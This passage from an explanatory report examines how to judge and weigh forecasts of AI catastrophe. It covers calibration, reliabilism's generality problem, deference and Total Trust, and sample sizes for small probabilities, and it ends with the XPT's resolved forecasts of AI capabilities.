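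Pettigrew answers by appealing to accuracy. If we calculate expected scores using the objective probability given the evidence, any strictly proper rule gives the best expected score to the credence that equals that probability. A calibrated response to the evidence is therefore the most accurate one available to someone who has only that evidence. This argument uses the same mathematics as his defence of the Principal Principle, and it leaves the same doubt about why a forecaster should calculate expected scores from objective probabilities instead of her own credences.

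Derr and colleagues give forecast users a more practical reason to care about calibration, which is that it lets them estimate their losses precisely. Suppose a frost would cost a fruit grower $1,000 if she left her trees uncovered. If the forecaster is calibrated, then on nights with a 20% forecast she will lose an average of $200 by leaving them uncovered, so covering them is worthwhile if it costs less than that. She can plan her budget without asking whether frost has an objective chance. But this works because she faces many such nights, so it doesn't extend to a single forecast of one catastrophe, where there is nothing to average over.

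### The generality problem

A single forecast is the output of many processes at once. An AI expert's 3% for extinction by 2100 comes from that person's forecasting in general, and also from their forecasting about AI, about the distant future, and about things that have never happened. Each of these processes has its own calibration, and the calibrations can differ greatly, as they did for the imaginary forecaster whose errors on elections and AI cancelled out.

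Philosophers call this the *generality problem*, and it affects every version of reliabilism. It resembles the insurer's problem of choosing a reference class for a new customer. A broad class can hide such errors, while a narrow one contains few cases. The narrowest class contains one forecast, so the frequency in it will be either 0 or 1.

Pettigrew borrows a solution from Juan Comesaña, who argued that every theory of justification already has to identify the evidence a belief rests on. Otherwise it could not distinguish someone who weighs the evidence from someone who has the same evidence but believes on a whim. Once we know the evidence, we can define the process as forming this credence in this event on that evidence. This picks out one process, but if the event is AI extinction, that process has no track record, because all of the forecaster's resolved forecasts were about other events.

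Tang allows other events to count toward whether a credence is justified. In his example, Ida is 90% confident that Darwin was born in 1809 because her biology teacher said so. Darwin's birth cannot happen repeatedly, so Tang would count the other claims about Darwin that she believes on the teacher's word. If about 90% of those are true, her credence may well be justified. But it is unclear why the class should be those claims rather than everything she hears from any teacher, or only what this teacher says in a low voice.

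Tang turns to William Alston for an answer. Alston thought the relevant process is the psychological mechanism that actually produced the belief. If Ida would have been only 60% confident on her father's word, then she handles his statements by a different mechanism from her teacher's. The same mechanism handles the teacher's statements in a high voice and a low voice if the pitch makes no difference to her.

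Suppose a superforecaster estimates the risk of extinction from AI the same way she estimates the price of oil, by finding a past frequency and adjusting it. Alston's test would put both forecasts in one class, so her record on oil would count as evidence for her AI forecast. It wouldn't count if she based her AI estimate on how convincing she found a philosophical argument. A listener can rarely tell how she reached her estimate, and she may not know either. Alston's answer also assumes that each belief has one definite mechanism behind it, which he defends only in part.

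Even if the mechanism is the same, it may work better on some subjects than on others. Finding a past frequency and adjusting it is a sensible method when there are many past cases, but a poor one when there are none. Alston's test might therefore settle whether the superforecaster is justified but leave the listener unsure how wrong her forecasts about AI are likely to be.

### Starting points and new evidence

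Beddor's *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* raises a different objection to Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew. On their accounts, someone can have fully justified credences while breaking the laws of probability or failing to update on evidence as those laws require. Beddor wants to combine reliabilism with these Bayesian rules because he thinks each makes up for a weakness in the other.

The Bayesian rules permit absurd starting points. Someone who starts out certain that the moon is made of green cheese can obey them and remain certain whatever she sees. Beddor therefore also requires starting credences to be accurate on average across situations relevantly similar to the real one. Suppose it is raining in half of these situations. A starting credence of 90% in rain then gets an average Brier score of 0.41, a credence of 20% gets 0.34, and a credence of 50% gets 0.25, the best possible score. Under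 any strictly proper scoring rule, the best starting credence equals the proportion of similar situations in which the event happens.

Beddor judges ways of updating by the same standard. Suppose the person can look out of the window, and appearances are right 90% of the time, whether it looks wet or dry. If she stays at 50% whatever she sees, her average score remains 0.25, but moving to 90% when it looks wet and 10% when it looks dry improves it to 0.09. Beddor shows that if her starting credences are as reliable as possible, Bayesian updating is the most reliable method that depends only on her evidence. The result assumes that this evidence is true and that she knows what evidence she has.

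But updating well doesn't help people who start with the wrong probability. Two XPT participants could both update flawlessly and still end far apart because they started far apart. On Beddor's account, at most one of them started with the ideal probability, but no one could tell which, if either, without knowing how often AI causes a catastrophe across similar situations.

Beddor also suggests that, to be justified, a credence need only be as reliable as the person can make it on that topic. This seems fair to forecasters, who can't do better than their best. But on a subject where everyone does badly, a justified forecast can still be a poor guide, so a listener who knows only that a forecast is justified knows little about how reliable it is.

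In one of his examples, Roxanne has never checked whether her car's petrol gauge works. On Monday it reads "full", so she concludes that the tank is full and counts the reading as correct. She does this every day and decides by the end of the week that the gauge is reliable. Her only evidence is the readings, and updating on those alone would not have made her so confident in the gauge. A listener would make the same mistake if she accepted the superforecasters' 0.38%, marked the AI experts down for having said 3%, and then trusted the superforecasters more because they had outperformed the experts. The question has not resolved, so she knows only that the two groups disagree.

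### What it means to defer

Full deference to an expert is usually written as

C(A | the expert says p) = p

Here C stands for the listener's credences before she hears the expert, and A is the event. The listener adopts whatever number the expert gives. The rule has the same form as the Principal Principle, with the expert's forecast in place of the chance.

Ned Hall distinguished two kinds of expert that people might defer to. Some have more evidence. A neighbour who has just driven over a mountain pass knows whether it is open without any special skill at weighing evidence. Others are better at judging evidence, like a statistician who helps a doctor interpret the results of a trial the doctor ran.

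The difference matters when the listener knows something that the expert doesn't. The doctor should not simply adopt whatever the statistician thought about the drug before seeing the results. She should ask what the statistician would conclude from them. The rule for this kind of expert is therefore

C(A | E, and the expert's credence in A given E is p) = p

where E is the listener's own evidence. Someone who had seen worrying unpublished test results at an AI company could use this rule with a superforecaster. She would have to describe the results and ask for a new number, because the published one doesn't take them into account.

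If the XPT's AI experts had differed from the superforecasters only in what they knew, sharing their arguments should have brought the groups' forecasts closer. The forecasts didn't converge, which suggests that the groups disagreed about how to judge the evidence. If so, a listener can't rely on one group for knowledge and the other for judgement.

#### A weaker kind of trust

Full deference is a demanding rule because it doesn't let a listener correct even an expert who is obviously too cautious. Suppose an expert only ever says 70% or 30%, and the listener believes that the event happens 80% of the time after he says 70% and 20% of the time after he says 30%. She would be foolish to ignore him, but she breaks the rule if she hears "70%" and moves to 80%.

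In 2021 Kevin Dorst and four co-authors proposed a weaker principle called Total Trust, which Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, restates. Applied to an event, it requires that

C(A | the expert says at least t) ≥ t

for every threshold t. If the listener learns that the expert's probability is at least 70%, hers must be at least 70% too. The same must hold for every other quantity the expert estimates, including the probability that the event won't happen. The cautious expert passes this test for the event in the example. An overconfident one who says 90% when the event happens 60% of the time, and 10% when it happens 40% of the time, fails it.

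Dorst and his co-authors proved that a listener totally trusts an expert if and only if she expects the expert to be at least as accurate as she is under every strictly proper scoring rule. Suppose she would say 50% every time without an expert, which gives her an expected Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. She expects the cautious expert to score 0.17 and the overconfident one to score 0.33, so she expects only the cautious expert to be more accurate than she is.

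The theorem needs *every* strictly proper rule because the Brier score alone can favor an expert whose forecasts would sometimes lead to worse decisions. Suppose an expert says 65% when the frequency is 60%, and 35% when it is 40%, while the listener says 50% in both cases. His expected Brier score is slightly better than her 0.25. But a doctor who should treat patients only when the probability of disease is above 62% would wrongly treat them if she relied on his 65% forecast when the frequency was 60%. A rule that gives enough weight to such thresholds ranks the expert below the listener, so he does not qualify for Total Trust. Molinari's new proof uses a related measure, which adds up the losing bets that a person's credences would lead her to accept and the winning bets they would lead her to refuse. On this measure, a listener totally trusts an expert only if she expects his credences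 to guide betting at least as well as her own.

The theorem is about what the listener expects, so she can use it to work out what trusting an expert commits her to, but not whether any particular expert deserves that trust. She can also limit her trust to some questions. She might totally trust a forecaster about how long a task AI systems will complete next year, but not about whether they will kill a tenth of humanity.

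### Evidence that a calibrated record leaves out

Suppose a weather forecaster has said 20% on 100 mornings and it rained on 20 of those days. His record is perfectly calibrated. The listener, however, has also kept a note of whether the sky was dark at dawn:

| Sky at dawn | Days | Rainy days | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Clear | 90 | 12 | 13% |
| All days | 100 | 20 | 20% |

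If the forecaster says 20% on another dark morning, her credence in rain should be close to 80%. His calibration is a reason to adopt 20% only for someone who hasn't seen the sky. The record supports C(rain | he says 20%) = 20%, but she needs C(rain | he says 20%, and the sky is dark). The two are equal only if the sky makes no further difference once she knows the forecast, for example because he has already taken it fully into account.

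A listener who defers completely therefore assumes both that the forecaster is calibrated and that nothing else she knows would change the probability once she has heard the forecast. A record of past forecasts can support the second assumption only if it sorts the forecasts by the evidence in question, as the table does. Nobody can produce such a table for arguments about AI catastrophe.

The subject of the question is also evidence, and a separate record on AI would serve the same purpose as the row for dark mornings. The listener then faces the generality problem, because she has to decide which features of the forecast matter, and the more features she considers, the fewer past cases match.

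A listener can also make the opposite mistake. If the forecaster has already considered the dark sky and lowered his estimate for a good reason, such as a dry wind, a listener who raises it again because of the clouds is counting them twice. People who go above an expert's estimate of AI risk because they have read an alarming report risk the same mistake, since the expert has probably read it too.

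### How much weight to give the expert

In practice, a listener is rarely sure whether an expert's reliability extends to the question at hand. Suppose her own credence in AI extinction is 0.4%, close to the median superforecaster's, and an expert tells her 3%. She thinks there is some probability, w, that the expert is reliable on this question. If so, she should adopt the 3%. If not, the expert's number gives her no information and she should stay at 0.4%. Her new credence is the average of the two:

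w × 3% + (1 − w) × 0.4%

If w is 20%, this gives 0.6% + 0.32% = 0.92%. If w is 80%, it gives 2.4% + 0.08% = 2.48%.

The listener heard the same expert and started from the same opinion in both cases, but ended up with nearly three times as much credence in one as in the other. Small improvements to either forecast would matter much less. If the expert spent another year on the question and revised the 3% to 3.5%, the listener's credence would rise by only 0.1 percentage points when w is 20%, and by 0.4 points when it is 80%. Raising w from 20% to 80% increases the listener's credence by 1.56 points.

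The expert's track record affects the result only through w. A thousand excellent forecasts about elections give the listener a reason to move towards 3% only if they make it more likely that the expert is also reliable about AI extinction. The value of w therefore depends on whether skill on short-run questions extends to forecasting catastrophes, which is an empirical question. The formula doesn't favour either side of the debate. Someone who starts at 3% and hears 0.4% from a superforecaster would end up at 0.92% if she gave the superforecaster a weight of 80%, and at 2.48% if she gave 20%.

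High forecasts move a listener's estimate more than low ones. If the expert had said 50%, a weight of 2% would more than triple the listener's estimate, from 0.4% to about 1.4%. A forecast of 0.004%, a hundredth of her own, would lower it only to about 0.32%, even with a weight of 20%. A listener who starts with a small credence should therefore be careful about how much weight she gives the most alarming forecasters.

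The example also assumes that hearing the number doesn't change w, which is doubtful. Before the expert spoke, the listener's credence was 0.4%, and she was willing to adopt whatever number a reliable expert gave her. If the expert's reliability has no bearing on the event itself, then to be coherent she must have expected a reliable expert's number to average 0.4%. So she can't have thought a reliable expert was more than about 13% likely to say 3% or higher, because 13% of 3% is already about 0.4%. The 3% should surprise her, and it may lead her to doubt the expert.

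Suppose she began with a w of 50%, and thought that a reliable expert had a 10% chance of forecasting 3% while an unreliable one had a 30% chance. Hearing a forecast of 3% would lower w to 25%, so her credence would rise to 1.05% instead of 1.7%. This isn't irrational, but it makes it easy to discount anyone who disagrees. If both sides in the XPT reasoned like this, each would have taken the other's numbers as evidence of poor judgement, which may partly explain why neither changed its view.

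### Several experts

Two experts who agree may deserve far more weight than one, or hardly any more. It depends on how much evidence they share.

Suppose the listener and two experts all started at 0.4%, and each expert then found a separate piece of evidence that raised his credence to 3%. The odds went from 1:249 to about 1:32, so each piece of evidence multiplies them by 7.7. If the pieces are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely once we know whether the event will happen, the listener should multiply her odds by 7.7 twice, which takes her to about 19%, far above either expert's forecast. But if both experts reached 3% by reading the same report, the second forecast adds no evidence and she should stop at 3%. Averaging the forecasts gives 3% in both cases, which is much too low when the evidence is independent.

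A second opinion on the same evidence still has some value, because it guards against one person's mistakes. How much depends on whether people make the same mistakes. Let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. If the errors are equally large on average, the mean forecast of n experts is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

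experts with unrelated errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the XPT's 80 domain experts would be worth just under two independent ones, and no number of additional experts could bring the total above two. Nobody has measured the real correlation for forecasts of extinction, and nobody can while the questions are unresolved. But it is unlikely to be low, since participants read each other's arguments for months and many of the experts had attended meetups of the same movement.

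The experts can also all be unreliable at once. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that skill in short-run forecasting extends to AI catastrophe. If that chance were independent for each of the 89 superforecasters, the chance that none was reliable on the question would be less than one in 400 million. But if the skill doesn't extend, it probably doesn't extend for any of them, so the chance that none is reliable remains close to 80%. It is therefore better to treat the superforecasters as a single source with one weight than to add up a separate weight for each.

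When experts disagree, a listener can't defer to all of them, even if they are all calibrated. In Dunn's example, 100 patients each have a swollen finger, and 70 of the fingers are broken. A doctor who checks only for swelling says 70% for every patient. A second doctor also asks about pain. She says 90% for the 50 patients in a lot of pain, 45 of whom have a broken finger, and 50% for the other 50, 25 of whom do. Both doctors are perfectly calibrated, yet they disagree about every patient. Dunn thinks relying on the second doctor is more justified, because she uses all the evidence the first doctor uses and more.

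This doesn't settle the disagreement in the XPT, because neither group has all of the other's evidence and skills. A listener could give each group a weight, but she would also have to allow for the possibility that neither is reliable on this question. Suppose she gives 40% to the superforecasters' 0.38%, 40% to the AI experts' 3%, and 20% to the possibility that neither is reliable. The two groups together contribute 1.35 percentage points to her credence. The rest depends on her estimate without them, and she can't use any forecaster's track record to determine what that estimate should be. If it is 0.4%, she ends up at 1.4%, and if it is 20%, she ends up at 5.4%, which is higher than either group's median.

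## How large a record must be, and why small probabilities are hard to check

The third step in the argument for trust requires a record too good to be luck, and how many questions that takes depends heavily on the size of the probabilities being forecast. A few hundred resolved questions can be enough to learn a fair amount about someone's forecasts between 10% and 90%, but usually very little about their forecasts below 1%.

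### Ordinary probabilities

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to each of 100 independent events, and 10% is right for all of them. On average 10 of the events will happen, but the number varies by luck, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 3. The usual 95% range, about two standard deviations either way, is 4 to 16, so a count of 15 wouldn't show that the forecaster is badly calibrated. Even a count of 10 wouldn't show good calibration, because events with a 6% or 15% chance could also produce it.

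Halving the range takes four times as many forecasts, so 400 would narrow it to between 7% and 13%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave 80 events a 10% chance would see 12 or more of them happen about one time in ten, so the imaginary forecaster who saw 12 happen may not have been overconfident.

Ranking two forecasters can take even more questions. Suppose every event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The XPT had 38 resolved questions by mid-2025. Over that many questions, the forecaster who says 60% would get the better Brier score nearly a quarter of the time. The forecaster who says 70% would need about 230 questions to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

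ForecastBench is a running comparison of AI models with human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the median superforecaster on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in March 2026. By April, after more questions had resolved, only one still did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison, but small samples often produce reversals like this.

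### Questions that resolve together

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. If their outcomes are correlated, the formula for experts who make similar mistakes also applies to the questions. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two outcomes, 100 questions give only about as much information as nine independent ones. The 95% range for a forecaster who says 10% then runs from zero to nearly 30%. Adding more questions of the same kind could never give more information than ten independent questions would.

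A single event can create this correlation by affecting many questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who forecasts American politics in 2025 before knowing who will win the 2024 presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over the possible winners, but a gambler picks one and answers every question as though that candidate had won.

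Suppose a contest has 50 questions about events that each have a 90% chance if one party wins an election and a 10% chance if the other does. If the election is a toss-up, the right forecast is 50% on every question, which earns a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler says 90% on every question. He can expect a score of 0.09 if he guessed the election correctly and 0.73 if he didn't. His average of 0.41 is much worse than the honest forecaster's score, but half the time his one lucky guess will look like skill on 50 questions. If many people or AI models enter the contest, the winner is likely to be someone who guessed right.

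Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with a new starting date, so that one election can't affect all the results. They add that an event like the COVID-19 pandemic is likely to affect almost all real-world questions in the same period, so writing more questions may not help much.

Long-range forecasts also overlap. If someone forecasts the next ten years every January, two consecutive forecasts share nine years, and one surprise can make both wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes a standard test of whether one forecaster's scores are better than another's. When forecasts are made several periods ahead, the test allows for correlation between scores whose periods overlap, which usually makes the result less certain.

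The XPT's resolved questions probably provide less evidence than 38 independent questions would. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and they covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI progress. Anyone who misjudged the general speed of AI progress would probably have missed several of the AI questions for that reason.

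### When nothing happens

For very small probabilities, the most common result is that no event occurs at all. If an event has probability p in each of n independent cases, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest probability that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Medical researchers use this formula for side effects. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, they can say with 95% confidence that its risk is below about 1 in 1,000. The same formula shows how many uneventful cases it takes to rule out a given probability:

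| Probability to rule out | Cases with no event |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.38% | 787 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

The formula gives an upper limit, not a best estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that drug companies using the formula to assign frequencies to unobserved side effects can make them look more common than they are. After 300 cases without an event, the limit is 1%, but Laplace's rule gives an estimate of about 0.33%.

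Survival to 2100 would barely help a listener choose between the XPT's two medians for AI extinction. The superforecasters' median implies a 99.62% probability of no extinction by then, and the AI experts' median implies 97%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters' figure by a factor of only 1.027 (99.62/97). Someone who began with equal confidence in the two figures would end up 50.7% confident in the superforecasters' figure.

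If there were many comparable cases, the factors would multiply. About 112 cases without an event would favour 0.38% over 3% by a factor of 20, a common standard for strong evidence. Even if 0.38% were correct, the chance of at least one event in 112 cases would be about one in three. A single event would favour the higher figure by a factor of 3/0.38, or 7.9, and cancel the evidence from about 78 uneventful cases. Whether AI extinction has any comparable cases is a separate problem.

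The medians for catastrophe, 2.13% and 12%, are easier to tell apart, because 28 uneventful cases would favour the lower one by a factor of 20. High forecasts with short deadlines are the easiest to check. Three years with no regulation, no coordinated slowdown and no catastrophe would favour a forecast of 1% over Marcus Williams's reported 70% by a factor of 3.3.

### Two forecasters who differ only on small probabilities

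In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an ordinary track record cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows and reports the true probability of every event. G does the same but never reports less than 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million.

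F is the better forecaster, but how many forecasts would it take for him to have a 95% chance of a better average score? Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is about a hundred million under the log score and about a trillion under the Brier score. Their reasoning, which leaves out constant factors, goes as follows, with ε standing for G's minimum of 0.01:

1. Only a fraction ε of the events, one in a hundred, have a true probability below ε. F and G make the same kind of forecast for all the others.
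2. On those tail events, F's expected advantage is about ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it is about ε² and ε³, or one part in ten thousand and one part in a million.
3. Scores vary from event to event with a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a typical error of √(0.1/N).
4. This error has to be much smaller than F's advantage. N must therefore be around 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which gives a hundred million and a trillion.

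These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different sets of events in the thought experiment. F might score worse only because more of his events turned out surprisingly, and averaging out that luck takes an enormous number of forecasts.

In a tournament, everyone can answer the same questions. F and G would then get identical scores on every event with a true probability of 1% or more, however lucky or unlucky the outcomes were. The difference between their total scores would depend only on the rarer events.

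A rough calculation, which is not in the essay, shows how much difference this makes. Consider the Brier score on an event whose true probability, p, is below ε. If the event doesn't happen, G loses more than F by ε² − p². If it does happen, G loses less than F by about 2(ε − p). Averaging over all values of p from 0 to ε, F's expected advantage is ε²/3 per tail event, and the variance of the difference between their scores is about ε³/3. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, his expected lead must be 1.64 times its standard deviation. The number of tail events this takes is

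1.64² × (ε³/3) ÷ (ε²/3)² ≈ 8/ε

or about 800. Under the log score, the advantage and the variance are both about ε/4, which leads to about 1,100 tail events. Since one event in a hundred is in the tail, F and G would have to answer roughly 100,000 questions in total under either rule. That is a thousandth of the essay's figure for the log score and a ten-millionth of its figure for the Brier score. The calculation is approximate, partly because only about five of the thousand or so tail events would happen, but the order of magnitude should be right.

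The essay therefore goes too far when it calls systematic overestimation of tail risks "simply empirically undetectable". An organiser who asked only about tail events could detect G's overestimation with about a thousand questions. If the true probabilities were all close to one in a million, about 300 questions in which the event didn't happen would be strong evidence against G's 1% estimate.

Still, nobody has a record that could show whether they habitually say 1% when they should say 0.1%. Few people will ever answer 100,000 questions, or even a thousand about events with a chance below 1%. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, but about half come from a single database of armed conflicts, so those questions may not be independent.

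#### Averages and recording errors

An average score gives very little weight to skill on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. Someone who always gives those base rates gets an average Brier score of 0.149. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but says 50% for the others improves this to 0.125. Another gives the base rate for the rare events but cuts her average score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15, which brings her overall average to about 0.10. She ranks higher, although someone worried about disasters would much rather listen to the forecaster who predicted every rare event.

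Mistakes in recording outcomes also make small probabilities hard to check. Suppose an organiser records the wrong outcome for 1% of questions. An event with a true probability of 0.1% then has about a 1.1% chance of being recorded as having happened. G's forecast of 1% is closer to this than F's 0.1%, so G will tend to outscore F, and adding more questions makes this more likely. Paleka and colleagues show that, under the log score, recording errors can reward forecasters who stay away from 0% and 100%. They also report error rates of 1% to 5% for one automated way of resolving questions. At those rates, a record can't be used to check probabilities far below 1% unless someone corrects the mistakes.

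#### Forecasts of how bad it could get

Some forecasts cover the size of a harm, for example by giving a probability for every possible number of deaths from AI accidents by 2050. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that two such forecasts can differ by any amount in how they treat the most extreme outcomes and still have almost the same expected score under any proper scoring rule.

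Suppose one forecast makes very large harms extremely unlikely. A second forecast is the same, except that it gives one part in a billion of its probability to a scenario in which very large harms are much more likely. That scenario accounts for nearly all the probability the second forecast gives to the most extreme harms, so the two forecasts differ enormously about the worst outcomes. But the expected score barely changes, because only a billionth of the total probability has moved.

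An organiser can't avoid the problem by asking forecasters only how quickly the probability falls as the harm grows. Suppose the honest answer is "slowly" if a forecaster gives the dangerous scenario any weight, and "quickly" otherwise. To reward honesty, a scoring rule would have to give "quickly" the higher expected score when the weight is zero and "slowly" the higher expected score when it is positive. But each answer's expected score changes smoothly with the weight, so if "quickly" scores higher at zero, it also scores higher at a sufficiently small positive weight, where the honest answer is "slowly".

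### A lead that lasts until the event

Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. One forecaster correctly says 2% every year, while a complacent one says 0%. In each year without a disaster, the complacent forecaster gets a perfect Brier score of zero and the accurate one scores 0.0004. There is about an even chance that 34 years will pass without a disaster, in which case the complacent forecaster will have the better record the whole time.

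When the disaster comes, the complacent forecaster loses 1 and the accurate one loses 0.96. This difference of 0.04 cancels the lead the complacent forecaster built up over 99 quiet years. Under the log score, the complacent forecaster gets an infinite penalty.

Over 100 questions on which no disaster happens, the complacent forecaster's lead adds up to 0.04, which is less than the 0.05 difference between saying 70% and 80% about one ordinary event that happens. Rounding 2% down to zero will therefore hardly help or hurt someone in a contest that ranks people by their average Brier scores, unless several disasters happen. The superforecasters earned their title in such a contest, so the title is little evidence of how well they judge events with a 1% chance.

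Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about the opposite error. They argue that because the log score penalizes underestimates so severely, a forecaster who is unsure of a tail probability should report the higher end of the range. In a footnote they say, more exactly, that a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the mean. If someone thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the mean is about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure and fifty times the lower one. Averaging the possibilities is enough to produce such a forecast, without any fear of penalties, though it can look alarmist to anyone who believes the lower figure.

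### Judging forecasters only after disasters

Complacent forecasters look good in quiet periods, but the public often looks at forecasts only after a disaster, which favours alarmists. Lerch and colleagues call this second problem the *forecaster's dilemma*. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, the press praised economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's conviction.

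To show how this distorts judgement, Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 values of a quantity that averages zero. One could think of it as the severity of a storm compared with a normal one. Part of each value was knowable in advance, but a larger part was pure luck. They compared three ways of forecasting it:

| Forecast | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The knowable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
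| Always zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| The knowable part plus 2.5 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Adding 2.5 to every forecast produces an average error across all cases about four times that of the best forecast, but it wins if the judges look only at the most severe cases. The same happened when the forecasts were full probability distributions and the judges used proper scoring rules. The effect disappears when most of the quantity can be known in advance, so it is a danger mainly where prediction is difficult.

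Real forecasts gave similar results. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that did best over the whole period lost its lead when they counted only the most extreme tenth of quarters. Judged on those quarters alone, all four models also seemed better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

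For a yes-or-no event, the incentive is easy to calculate. If judges score only the events that happened, the best forecast is always 100%. If they score every case but give ten times as much weight to those in which the event happened, someone who believes 3% should report

(10 × 0.03) ÷ (10 × 0.03 + 0.97)

or about 24%. The scoring rule was proper before the judges added the weights, but it no longer is. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that exaggeration costs the forecaster nothing while the disaster doesn't happen, because nobody checks. It also shows that even a calibrated forecaster seems to have underestimated extreme events when people look back only at those events.

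Evidence about human forecasters is consistent with this. Lerch and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, who found that economists in a Wall Street Journal survey who predicted extreme outcomes well tended to do worse overall. They also cite Tetlock's finding that the experts who got the most media attention were less accurate.

The remedy is to count all the cases and group them by forecast instead of outcome, as a calibration table does. Statisticians have also designed proper scoring rules that focus on extreme outcomes. In the simulation, these rules ranked the best forecast first again. But Lerch and colleagues found that when few or no extreme outcomes have occurred, such rules favour the forecaster who gave extreme outcomes the lowest probability, even if a higher probability was correct.

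No AI-caused catastrophe on the XPT's definition has happened, so scoring forecasts of one today would rank anyone who said 0% first, the superforecasters next and the AI experts last. A smaller disaster could quickly reverse the public's ranking. If an AI-driven disaster of the size in the LEAP panel's question happens by 2050, the public may give most of the credit to people who said it was certain, although the event would favour the superforecasters' 70% over the experts' 62% by a factor of only 1.13.

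## How forecasts of AI capabilities have fared

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AI catastrophe, but many forecasts of AI capabilities have resolved, and they are the only track record on AI itself. Most experts and superforecasters underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing them. Forecasts of AI's effects outside these tests have included both overestimates and underestimates.

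### The first 38 questions from the XPT

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 XPT questions that had resolved. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. So superforecasters and domain experts both seem to have known things that the public didn't.

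Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The institute explains that these rules suit many of the questions, which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done badly on AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly. Even so, these results give little reason to adopt any single participant's forecast.

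Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy over individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There is weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat extrapolating the trend. Most participants made the same mistake about AI, and a median only cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person.

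### Four surprises about AI

The institute reports the probabilities each group gave to four AI outcomes that later happened. Three are benchmark scores. MATH consists of competition problems for school students, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts. The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

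| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more so. Their average probability for the four outcomes was 9.7%, against 24.6% for the experts.

The institute doesn't calculate how strongly these results favour the experts' view of AI progress, so the arithmetic here and in the next two paragraphs is this report's own. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply their probabilities. The chance of all four would then be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts', so the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

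But the outcomes weren't independent. They all depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, so someone who underestimated that would have got all four wrong. In the extreme case, whenever the least likely outcome happens, the others happen too. The chance of all four is then the chance of the Olympiad gold, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. On that assumption, the results favour the experts by only 3.7 to 1.

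The real weight is probably much closer to 3.7 than to 65. Someone who started with equal confidence in the two sets of probabilities would end up more than 98% confident in the experts' set if the outcomes were independent, but only 79% confident if they were linked as closely as possible. These four questions may exaggerate the typical error, because the institute singled them out as surprises from a set of 38 that included other measures of AI progress.

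Climate experts expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. AI experts also expected more change in their field than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were more accurate. These differences don't show in the overall results, where experts and superforecasters tied.

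### Benchmarks and the wider world in 2025

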